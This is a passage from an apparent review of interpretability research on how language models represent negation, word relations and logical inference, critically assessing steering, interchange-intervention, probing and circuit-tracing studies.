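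The overlap varied between yes-or-no questions. The direction for whether one word is broader or narrower than another, derived using the same vocabulary, and the direction for whether a request is harmful had similarities to the validity direction of between −0.17 and 0.13. A direction connected with word breadth can therefore be almost at right angles to the one for validity. This is only limited evidence that the models represent an operation, because they had to answer a question about word breadth, and the direction may represent that answer.

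A model's verdicts can also be separated in practice from the information behind them. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation in the truth task from the average in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the accuracy gap between arguments whose plausibility matched their validity and those where it didn't from 34.8 to 7.2 percentage points, while overall accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent.

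A verdict direction may take part in the inference. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this on SNLI pairs and school science questions in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They moved the model's representation of a premise along a truth direction and checked whether the representation of the hypothesis moved along the same direction. Their results suggest that it does, so the model's estimate of whether the premise is true seems to influence its estimate for the hypothesis. However, they measured both estimates with the same kind of probe, and irrelevant premises often shifted the estimates too.

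A model could have general verdict directions and still represent operations. A negation could affect the answer partly by moving a sentence from accepted to rejected, and "fired" could do the same, while other directions encode which of the two occurred. But verdict directions make a flipped label harder to interpret. If a negation vector's component along the verdict direction is four fifths of its length, a push of strength 20 moves the model 16 along that direction and 12 perpendicular to it, and the verdict component alone might flip the label.

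The remaining 12 can be tested separately. Aljaafari and colleagues removed a label subspace and measured selectivity again, but they didn't steer with what was left. If steering with the rest of the negation vector, at its natural size, turned contradictions with a negative premise into entailments and left neutral pairs unchanged, a general verdict could not explain the result.

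## Removing or exchanging the facts behind a label

The result of a steering experiment depends on how the experimenter builds and scales the vector. An interchange intervention avoids both choices because it inserts a state from another run of the same model. It can also show whether the model first computes a fact about the words and then uses it to reach the label, which steering towards "contradiction" can't show.

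### Exchanging one word relation for another

MoNLI, the dataset from Geiger and colleagues, suits this test because the relation between two nouns and whether "not" is present determine every label. In one pair labeled entailment, the premise is that the three children are not holding plants, and the hypothesis is that they are not holding flowers.

To test whether a particular activation holds the relation between the nouns, an experimenter runs the model on a second pair in which the new noun is broader, such as "A man is walking a pug" and "A man is walking a dog". The experimenter then copies the activation from the same place in this run into the first run. If the activation holds the relation, the model should now treat "flowers" as broader than "plants". After "not", a broader noun gives "neutral", so the answer should change from "entailment" to "neutral".

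Both pairs are labeled "entailment", so copying an already computed label from one run to the other would not change the answer. The model should answer "neutral" only if it combines the relation from the second pair with the "not" from the first. The table gives the predictions for this second pair and three others.

| Second pair | Its own label | Answer about the children if the state holds the word relation | Answer if the state holds the label |
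|---|---|---|---|
| walking a pug → a dog | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| walking a dog → a pug | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| not walking a pug → a dog | neutral | neutral | neutral |
| not walking a dog → a pug | entailment | entailment | entailment |

The two accounts differ only when one pair contains "not" and the other doesn't. That is true of about half of all possible swaps in MoNLI, which has 1,202 pairs with "not" and 1,476 without.

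### BERT's treatment of "not" in 2020

Geiger and colleagues first checked whether ordinary NLI models could label these pairs. BERT, trained on SNLI, got 94.4 per cent of the positive pairs right but only 2.2 per cent of the negated ones, where guessing would score 50. It apparently treated the negated pairs as if "not" were absent. SNLI provided little training on such pairs, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. But adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the result.

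They then fine-tuned the models on some of the negated pairs and tested them on others with different nouns. BERT's accuracy on negated pairs rose to 90.0 per cent, and it still scored 90.5 per cent on SNLI. A much simpler network that adds up word vectors reached 95.5 per cent on the negated pairs, though its SNLI score fell from 78.9 to 65.9 per cent. Since such a simple model can also score well on the negated pairs, BERT's accuracy on them reveals little about how it reaches its answers.

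Probes didn't help much either, because they couldn't pick out the places that mattered. Geiger and colleagues trained them at 36 places in the fine-tuned BERT, covering the two nouns and the special token that starts the input in each of its 12 layers. The word relation was easy to read at 34 of these places and the label at 32.

The swaps were more selective. Geiger and colleagues tried some swaps at all 36 places and chose the most promising, the hypothesis noun at the third layer. They ran about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples, then looked for groups of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer. They found four separate groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest contains 3.7 per cent of MoNLI, and the four together contain about 9 per cent.

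A single failed swap keeps an example out of a group, so these percentages are not success rates. In the group of 98, all 9,506 swaps between different examples worked. If swaps had changed the answer at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below one in a hundred million. The search was rough and could have missed larger groups, and it covered only one place.

Still, random answers are an easy baseline to beat. A swap that does nothing gives the predicted answer whenever both examples have the same word relation. To guard against this, the search required some swaps to change the answer. This ensures that a group contains both word relations, but not that it contains both positive and negated sentences. In a group of only negated sentences, the word relation determines the label, so swapping the representation of the label would work just as well as swapping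 that of the word relation. The success rate for swaps between positive and negated pairs would be better evidence than the size of the groups.

Layer 3 is early for a model to have computed the label, which somewhat favours the word relation, but the probes could already read the label there. The largest group covered only 13 of MoNLI's 69 narrower nouns, so BERT may have handled only some families of words this way. Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT "partially embeds" a theory of negation and word relations.

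### Quantified sentences

A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned the same idea into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They call an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching state in the network.

Their illustration is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, then adds the third to that sum. The experimenter runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the state that supposedly holds the first sum into a run on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally output 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the state held the final total, the output would be 15, and if it played no part, the output would still be 6.

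They applied the method to MQNLI, a dataset of computer-written sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". A program based on MacCartney and Manning's natural logic computes each label by finding the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, then between the whole sentences. BERT labelled 88.5 per cent of the test pairs correctly. A BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, labelled 46.3 per cent correctly.

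For each phrase relation in the program, Geiger and colleagues swapped states between 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, making a million swaps at each place in the model, and again looked for groups without a failed swap. BERT had sizeable groups for almost every relation, and the BiLSTM's were much smaller. For the relation between the objects of the two sentences, the best place was BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the premise's object. Swaps worked at only a few places for that relation, although probes could detect it at almost every place tested.

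However, BERT's training included the correct relation for every pair of matching phrases, as well as for whole sentences. Without these extra examples, its test accuracy was only 54.5 per cent. The study therefore shows that a network can learn to use intermediate relations when it is trained on them, but it is weaker evidence that a model trained on labels alone, or on ordinary text, would learn to do so.

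Both studies examined BERT, a small 2018 model, fine-tuned on one kind of sentence. BERT's failure with "not" and the success of the swaps therefore provide little evidence about current language models that answer from a prompt.

### A relation, or only two words

Copying a whole activation copies everything it holds, including information unrelated to the fact being studied. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search to find the part of an activation that holds that fact. Because a network may spread one fact over many numbers, the method rotates the space of activations and exchanges only a few of the rotated coordinates. It adjusts the rotation so that the swaps produce the answers predicted by a hypothesized algorithm.

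They repeated the MoNLI experiment with this method on a BERT model fine-tuned to label every pair correctly. Every swap gave the predicted answer, but the subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the nouns could be split into two parts, one for each noun. It therefore recorded "pug" and "dog" rather than the fact that one is broader than the other.

A model could pass the original test by storing either the two nouns or the relation between them. If the experimenter copies "pug, dog" into the run about the children, later layers can compare those nouns, find that the second is broader, and answer "neutral". The experimenter can try to distinguish these cases by exchanging a single noun. If the model stores the nouns, copying only "dog" should leave it with the unrelated pair "plants, dog", whereas a state that holds only "broader" contains no separate noun to exchange.

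The split doesn't always occur. The same paper trained a small network on sequences of four symbols to judge whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. In that network, the search found states for "these two match" that could not be split into the separate symbols.

For semantic operations, this is the form of the vocabulary explanation that is hardest to rule out. A model that carries "hired" and "fired" forward has enough information to recognise an antonym, and swapping that state can change the label exactly as the theory predicts, even though the model has not yet represented antonymy. It may do so in a later layer, or it may compute the label directly from the two verbs.

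### Removing monotonicity and word relations

Another way to test whether a model uses a fact is to delete it. *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) found that popular NLI models carry little information about monotonicity, and that targeted fine-tuning adds to it and improves their answers on difficult pairs. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether the models use this information.

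They used NLI-XY, which resembles MoNLI but has more kinds of context and includes unrelated nouns. The context's monotonicity and the relation between the nouns together determine the label. To delete one of these facts, they trained a linear probe for it and removed from the activations the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new probes until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common class, then passed the altered activations to the model's final classifier. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two models that did best on the original data, where each was about 80 per cent accurate. Both are versions of RoBERTa with different fine-tuning.

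| Information removed | Model 1: probe | Model 1: NLI | Model 2: probe | Model 2: NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | −40.4 | +0.1 | −36.5 | +0.1 |
| Monotonicity | −46.2 | −0.1 | −43.3 | 0.0 |
| Both | −44.0 | +0.3 | −49.6 | −1.7 |
| The label itself | −37.5 | −1.6 | −24.9 | −16.5 |

No model can give correct labels without any information about the label, yet in the last row the first model lost only 1.6 points. The usual reasoning therefore fails, and the first three rows don't establish that the models use neither fact.

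Rozanova and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the size of the model's representation space. When a fact has only two or three possible values, the procedure removes only a few of very many directions, and the same information may remain elsewhere in the model. Removing a few random directions had no effect either, so the standard comparison with random removal is uninformative in this setting.

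The result also conflicts with the paper's description of the final classifier as linear. A linear classifier is itself a linear probe for the label, and this one still labels 78 per cent of the pairs correctly, using activations from which probes supposedly could no longer read the label. Either the removal was incomplete or the classifier isn't linear. The second is a real possibility because the standard RoBERTa classifier has a non-linear step before its final scores.

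The first two rows are less surprising than they look for a different reason. Rozanova and colleagues removed the information from the last layer, where the model may have already worked out the label. It would then have no further use for the word relation, even if it had needed it ten layers earlier. (This excuse doesn't cover the third row, since the two facts jointly determine the label.)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain more generally why removing a state and inserting one can give different results in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, disrupting one has no effect, but inserting the right state into either one restores the answer. If both are needed, disrupting either one damages the answer, and inserting only one restores nothing. In one study they cite, other components compensated for about 70 per cent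 of the effect lost to a disruption.

Because removal was uninformative, Rozanova and colleagues tried the reverse, which they call mnestic probing, and deleted everything except the directions the probes had found. Accuracy recovered quickly when they kept the directions for the label or for both facts together, and nearly as quickly when they kept the directions for the word relation. It recovered barely faster with the directions for monotonicity than with random ones. They take this as evidence that the classifier uses the word relation, but leave open whether it uses monotonicity.

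But a similar difference could appear even if the last layer held only the label. Unrelated nouns never give entailment, so a probe for the word relation will find directions that partly predict the label. Monotonicity alone predicts the label much less well, because either kind of context can lead to either label.

Editing the sentences instead of the activations can avoid these problems. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) replaced either the context or the nouns in NLI-XY pairs. A new context with a different monotonicity, or new nouns with a different relation, should change the label, so a good model's answer should nearly always change too. If the new context has the same monotonicity, or the new nouns have the same relation, the label should stay the same and the answer should hardly ever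 change.

Models with similar benchmark scores behaved very differently in this test. Several treated contexts as upward monotone by default and ignored negation, as BERT had done on MoNLI. Comparing the two kinds of edit is a good check for reliance on surface cues, but it gives no information about internal states, because editing the text changes everything the model computes from it.

### Changing the words for "true" and "false"

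*Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024) reports the most relevant swaps for larger models. The models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters and included Llama 3.1 70B, learned the task from solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Tao, Chen and Liu hypothesized that a model first works out an answer and then translates it into whatever label words the examples use.

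The experimenters left out neutral pairs and wrote one prompt with the labels "true" and "false" and another with "cat" for true and "dog" for false. For example, the model might answer "true" to one pair in the first prompt and "dog" to a different pair in the second. They then copied the activation at the last token from the first run into the second, at the same layer. If that activation represents the answer but not yet the word for it, the second run should now produce "cat", which neither run had produced by itself.

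The effect of a swap depended on the layer. In Gemma-7B, swaps at layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer at "dog". At layers 18 to 20, at least 70 per cent of swaps changed the answer to the predicted word for nearly all the label words tested, including "foo" and "bar". At later layers the model increasingly answered "true", so it had apparently selected the word by then. The other models showed the same sequence on several NLI datasets and in classifying film reviews.

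The copied activation might contain the two sentences, in which case the later layers could be solving the problem afresh. To test this, Tao and colleagues gave the first run a different task, such as detecting a negation or deciding whether a text came from fiction or government files, while the second run still did NLI. In all but one case, the answer to the other task carried over clearly more often than chance. They regard this as weaker evidence because the success rates varied widely between tasks.

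The experiment separates the verdict from its wording but not from the operation behind it, because "did not hire" and "fired" would both transfer as "false". The second experiment suggests that the transferred state isn't specific to inference, since a model doing NLI uses the transferred answer to "Is there a negation?" as its verdict. A general yes-or-no signal, like the axis that Lu and colleagues found, would explain this well. Tao and colleagues say they can't tell what the earlier layers compute, or whether it counts as inference.

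A swap can test for the operation only if the answer depends on that operation. In MoNLI, "not" creates this dependence, because the same word relation leads to different labels in positive and negated sentences. Aljaafari and colleagues' data lack such a contrast, but an experimenter could run the company sentences through their four models with a broader or narrower noun, with and without "not", and then exchange states between the positive and negated versions.

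### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that swapping a learned subspace can produce the predicted answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Swaps of a whole state don't have this weakness.

For example, a tiny network with three internal units outputs its input unchanged. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but if it were set to another value, the network would add twice that value to the output. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. An input of 3 gives the internal state (3, 0, 3), and an input of 7 gives (7, 0, 7).

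We now exchange only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal between the first two units. The difference between the states is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto that diagonal is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the first state gives (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. A successful swap should produce this output, but this swap did not change the third unit, which is the only one that contributes to the output in the two original states.

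Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation and repeating the swap. Here that leaves the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap does nothing, revealing the illusion. If an effect survives this test, that is evidence against an illusion.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this criterion also rules out explanations that everyone would accept. A direction can hold a fact the network uses and still have a component that later layers ignore, because a network need not write its facts only along the directions it later reads. The paper also attributes the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. It shows that an ignored component doesn't by itself discredit a direction, though a given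 successful swap may still not have used the normal route.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A more radical objection is that, without restrictions on the map between the network's states and the algorithm's variables, one can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this under fairly mild assumptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as the map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

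If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can recognise the input from its activation and assign it whatever value the algorithm requires, much as a look-up table can give perfect answers. The experimenter then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. With non-linear maps, swaps succeeded every time even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for perfect success. The simplicity of the map may therefore be better evidence than the success of the swaps, but there is no agreed way to weigh the two.

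The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable it represents non-linearly, although small networks trained on special tasks seem to do so. This is some reason to accept the restriction, but it is weakened by the fact that researchers had mostly searched with linear methods.

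*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear maps can also mislead. An activation can contain one direction along which two kinds of input differ and another that pushes the output towards a certain answer. A learned map can join the two into a single feature, so that exchanging this feature between inputs that differ along the first direction also moves the state along the second. The swap then succeeds even though the network itself never links the two directions.

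They first demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English follows: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. They found a feature in Pythia-1B that appeared to represent this rule, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Their more worrying case is the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which other researchers had proposed as a real intermediate step. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the learned feature changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model still got 98.8 per cent of the sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Deleting two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 per cent.

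They treat this as strong but not conclusive evidence, because a model may compensate for a deletion. They also plotted where the inputs lie in the two dimensions. For a genuine feature, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false features, both kinds of input lay together in a neutral region, and only the swap moved them out of it.

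The six-operation study found both parts of such a feature. Probing identified directions that distinguish negation from the other operations, and steering identified directions that produce "contradiction". A learned swap could combine the two and seem to prove that the model derives the label from the operation. A high success rate from repeating the work with distributed alignment search would therefore be weak evidence until researchers had also tried deleting the feature and checked where unaltered inputs lie.

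Training can also exaggerate a subspace's effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned swaps with swaps of the whole state at the same place. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire state. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so swapping the rest of the state must have moved the answer in the opposite direction by about twice the whole effect. Most of the excess came from a training objective that rewards ever larger effects, and disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the swap to match the effect of the whole swap instead.

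They recommend reporting the whole-state swap as a reference because it involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed. The MoNLI and MQNLI experiments of 2020 and 2021 used such swaps, so they avoid the problems of dormant pathways and joined directions. But a whole activation may hold the nouns, their relation and the label, so a successful swap doesn't show which of these changed the answer.

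## Tracing the components that carry out an operation

Swapping a whole activation can show that a place in the model matters, but not which components put the relevant information there. To find those components, researchers trace circuits. A circuit is a set of components, mostly attention heads and MLPs, that together produce a particular behaviour, and the connections that carry information between them. It is necessary if disabling it disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything else is disabled.

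In 2026, three groups traced the components that carry out negation, one of the six operations that Aljaafari and colleagues compared. All three asked models to complete a sentence or answer a question rather than judge the relation between two sentences, so their findings are only indirect evidence about NLI.

### Sensitive to "not" but often wrong

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, built pairs of prompts that differ by one word. "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should continue with "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog". They put 162 such questions into four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs, and ran them through six base models with about 7 billion parameters. (Base models have learned only to predict text, without further training to follow instructions.)

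They scored the models in two ways. Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of cases in which the model scores "dog" above "frog". Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which replacing "indeed" with "not" raises the score of "dog" relative to that of "frog". Suppose "frog" scores 6 points above "dog" after "indeed" and 1 point above it after "not". The pair counts towards sensitivity because the model responded to "not", but the answer is wrong because "frog" still scores higher.

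| Model | Accuracy with "indeed" | Accuracy with "not" | Sensitivity | Accuracy with "not", late attention switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

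On negated prompts, the models did little better than chance at choosing between the two answers, but adding "not" almost always moved their scores in the right direction.

The contrast is probably smaller than these figures indicate. Non-amphibians far outnumber amphibians, so a model could give "frog" a probability of 3 per cent and share 90 per cent among a hundred other animals, and the test would still mark it wrong because "frog" is more probable than "dog". Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with several answers on each side, which raised accuracy to between 53 and 64 per cent. But they averaged the scores instead of adding up the probabilities, so the imbalance remains. Sensitivity is also an easy standard to meet. The word "indeed" may itself make "frog" more probable, and a model could then seem sensitive to "not" merely because "not" lacks that effect. A prompt with neither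 word would be a better baseline.

### Late attention that favours the wrong answer

Disabling components gives better evidence that the models process "not". If a model has computed the negation by some middle layer and later layers override it, disabling those later layers should improve the answer.

Zhou and colleagues restricted all attention heads from a chosen layer onward so that each could attend only to the first token and the current one. This keeps the heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt. It changes attention fairly little, because 64 to 80 per cent of the last token's attention already falls on those two tokens.

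Accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model, by 8 to 21 points. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model, such as layer 17 of 32 in Llama. Attention heads from that layer on, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut heads, seem to promote "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", whatever word comes before. The gain can't be explained by a general push away from "frog", since accuracy on the "indeed" prompts stayed close to its original level. But Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure the gain, which inflates it a little. The models also still get about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention is only part of the problem.

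The shortcut appears to form early in training. Across OLMo 2's training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply and then partly recovered, while the model was sensitive to "not" from early on.

### Suppressing "gas" or constructing "not a gas"

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could promote animals in general and then demote amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a vector that represents "not an amphibian" and use it to promote animals that fit, which they call construction. Only construction requires the model to combine "not" with the phrase after it into a new representation.

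They traced the route in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One of their prompts asks for things that are not gases at room temperature, and in Llama the steps are roughly these:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the last word of the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a linear classifier reading the activation there can tell almost perfectly whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed".
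2. Around layer 14, attention carries information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in a few layers around this one, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply.
3. What attention adds at this point already favours the word "solid". They found this by applying the model's final matrix to the attention output.
4. Later MLPs turn this into possible answers. A sparse autoencoder feature at layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic".

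The classifier in the first step may be detecting only which of two words came earlier, so by itself it is weak evidence about meaning. "Solid", which names what remains when gases and liquids are ruled out, is more informative. It is neither "not" nor "gas", so the model must have combined the two or retrieved a stored opposite of "gas". The attention output similarly favoured "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for places not located near the ocean.

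To measure how common this is, Zhou and colleagues used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the ten most promoted and ten most demoted words at each of nine middle layers. It identified at least one promoted word related to "not Y" (where Y is the negated phrase) for more than 80 per cent of the examples, and at least one demoted word related to Y for more than 30 per cent. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude that the models both construct the meaning of "not Y" and suppress Y, but mostly construct.

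The evidence for construction is good in individual cases, but the comparison of 80 with 30 per cent is uneven, because almost anything can count as "not biodegradable" and few words relate closely to "biodegradable". The instructions to the annotating model, for example, list "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Each example has ninety words to read, so some matches will occur by chance. Running the same annotation on the "indeed" prompts would show how many. The evidence for the last step also comes from few cases. Zhou and colleagues inspected roughly twenty examples by hand and found interpretable features promoting an answer in eight.

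### Ruling out a single answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, reached a different account by testing eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models had answered the original versions correctly. Their average rates of repeating the original answer ranged from 37 to 71 per cent, with 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. People rarely ask such questions in earnest, so a model may sometimes be treating "not" as a slip. But models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. One would expect the opposite if they used that answer to work out what to exclude.

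Yoon and colleagues then traced the process in Gemma 3 12B, using cases where the model did change its answer. Information about "not" travels first to the words that set the type of answer, such as "the capital of", and from there, in the middle layers, to the end of the prompt. The resulting activation differences are similar across questions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to their mean at layer 22. Subtracting this mean difference from the activation for a negated question restored the model's original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases.

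This is the same kind of vector as the mean direction in the six-operation study, but here the label can't explain its effect. The original answer varies between questions (Madrid is the answer to only one of them), so a vector that favoured one fixed answer couldn't restore them all. The vector might still encode a more general instruction than negation, such as "give a different answer of the same type".

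The later processing supports this reading. Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer, others strengthen the type of answer (a city, for instance), and some MLP neurons promote a favoured candidate, such as Paris. These neurons tend to promote similar candidates whichever answer the question excludes. The model is especially likely to repeat its original answer when that answer is also the favoured candidate, whereas a vector that represented "any capital except Paris" would not promote Paris.

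The two accounts may differ because they are based on different kinds of questions. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, which are named categories, while "not Madrid" leaves every other city. A model may construct a representation of the remaining options when they form a familiar class, and otherwise weaken the excluded answer and fall back on another.

The studies all found that a model can respond internally to "not" and still answer wrongly. Yoon and colleagues compared successes, where the model changed its answer, with failures, where it repeated the original one. In successes, one head in Gemma reduced its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent. In failures, the reduction was smaller, from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. Doubling the change in the selected neurons made the model stop giving its original answer in 41 per cent of the failures.

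A model may represent an operation and still give the wrong answer, unlike a look-up table, which gives right answers without representing any operation. For example, a model that wrongly labels "The company did not hire new engineers" as entailed may have registered the negation before a stronger association overrode it. An experimenter who analyses only correctly answered pairs therefore can't tell whether the operation was missing from the others.

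### Two heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for a negation circuit in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers. They generated 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and measured

score = log P(target | affirmative beginning) − log P(target | negated beginning),

where the target is the same word in both cases. The heads with the most influence were in layers 4 to 6, above all head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. Disabling the top heads raised the score on sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", while disabling random heads had little effect.

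It's hard to say what these heads do, because Al Mofael and colleagues treat a positive score as a failure. If the target is "France", a model that handles negation correctly should assign it a higher probability after "Paris is the capital of" than after "Paris is not the capital of", so the score should be positive. On this reading, GPT-2 succeeds on all of the sentences about capitals, where they report a failure rate of 100 per cent.

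A second result is puzzling whichever sign counts as success. Inserting some of the activations from the affirmative run into the negated run should normally move the score towards 0, because replacing all of them would make the two probabilities equal and the score 0. But for sentences about abilities, the average score started at 0.96 and the insertion raised it further.

The effect also reversed on xNot360, an outside collection of 360 sentence pairs, where disabling the heads lowered the score from 0.762 to 0.755. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that the heads carry a bias towards affirmative statements in the study's own sentences but may amplify words such as "not" in natural text. All three studies indicate that attention in the middle of the model matters for negated sentences, but this one doesn't settle whether the heads it found process negation or work against it, as Zhou and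 colleagues' shortcut heads do.

### Syllogisms and the repeated term

Circuit studies of logic go further and test whether a set of components can carry out an operation by itself. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), two of whom also worked on the six-operation study, gave GPT-2 Medium syllogisms with random letters for terms, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct continuation is C, and they measured how much higher the model scored C than B.

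Some heads in the earlier layers promote the wrong letter, B, because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Other heads match the second B with the first. Head 10 in layer 11 uses this match to write a vector that lowers the score for B, countering the earlier heads, and later heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

To test the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads with their averages. Replacing the circuit's heads destroyed the preference for C, and replacing all the other heads left it intact. The same was true when they used numbers instead of letters, or "each … is" instead of "all … are".

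With real words, the circuit was still necessary in every case, but it was largely sufficient only for true premises, such as "All men are humans", and not for false ones, such as "All people are blond". Other heads, which probably carry general knowledge, must contribute when the premises are false. Changing the subject of the syllogism should make no difference to the choice between B and C. It made almost none with letters, but with words it lowered the model's preference for the right answer by several times its original size.

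The circuit may respond more to repetition than to "all". The rule "avoid the term that has occurred twice" gives the right answer for this syllogism without using the quantifier. In "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", B also occurs twice, but B is the right continuation and C doesn't follow. If the circuit still lowered B there, it would be tracking repetition. All fifteen syllogism forms that Kim and colleagues tested are valid, so they don't include this case.

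The results on those forms fit this suspicion. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which GPT-2 reached at least 60 per cent accuracy, and none of the four contains "no" or "not". On the ten forms with a negative premise, accuracy was between 4 and 59 per cent. The circuit was also necessary and sufficient for one form on which accuracy was only 43 per cent, so a circuit can meet both criteria even when the model is usually wrong.

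Llama 3.2 1B and two Pythia models showed similar patterns. In two Qwen models, the suppression occurred at the end of the prompt instead of at the last term of the second premise.

### Finding the rule and the fact

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) used problems that require a model to ignore irrelevant information. A typical problem gives the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. Solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write a short proof. For this problem, the proof begins with "A is true". The researchers studied the first word of the proof because the model must find the right rule and the right fact before it can write "A".

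In Gemma 2 9B, a circuit of 13 attention heads carries out the operation. The heads are of four kinds, which act in turn. The first kind attends from the queried variable to the rule about it, the second moves that information to the end of the prompt, the third attends to the facts, and the fourth attends to the variable that begins the answer.

To test whether these 13 heads are enough, the experimenters ran the model on one problem but fixed the outputs of all other heads to those from a version whose question was about E. They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1.0 is its normal preference for the right answer and −1.0 is an equally strong preference for the wrong one. Fixing every head gave −1.0. Letting the 13 heads run freely gave 0.94, and a similar circuit in Mistral 7B reached 0.98. Removing any one kind of head from the Gemma circuit lowered the score to between 0.17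 and −1.11.

The 13-head circuit accounts for how the model responds to a change of question. These figures don't mean that it does 94 per cent of the reasoning, because the MLPs ran freely throughout and the fixed heads still supplied everything the two versions have in common, including the text of the rules and facts. *A Implies B* describes verifying that a reasoning circuit is sufficient as a major open problem, partly because erasing what the lower layers do could break everything that depends on them.

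Most of these heads find information instead of applying a logical operation to it. Some heads in the larger Gemma 2 27B come closer to applying one. They attend to "and" and "or" in the rules, and they strongly affect the answer when the only change is from "and" to "or". *A Implies B* found no comparable heads with a strong role in the 9B model, but it tested that model only on problems with "or".

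*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven rules of logic in four models. The facts mattered mostly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers, even when the expression came before the facts. Because this order held for all the rules, it shows when a model uses each part of the problem, but not how the model tells one rule from another.

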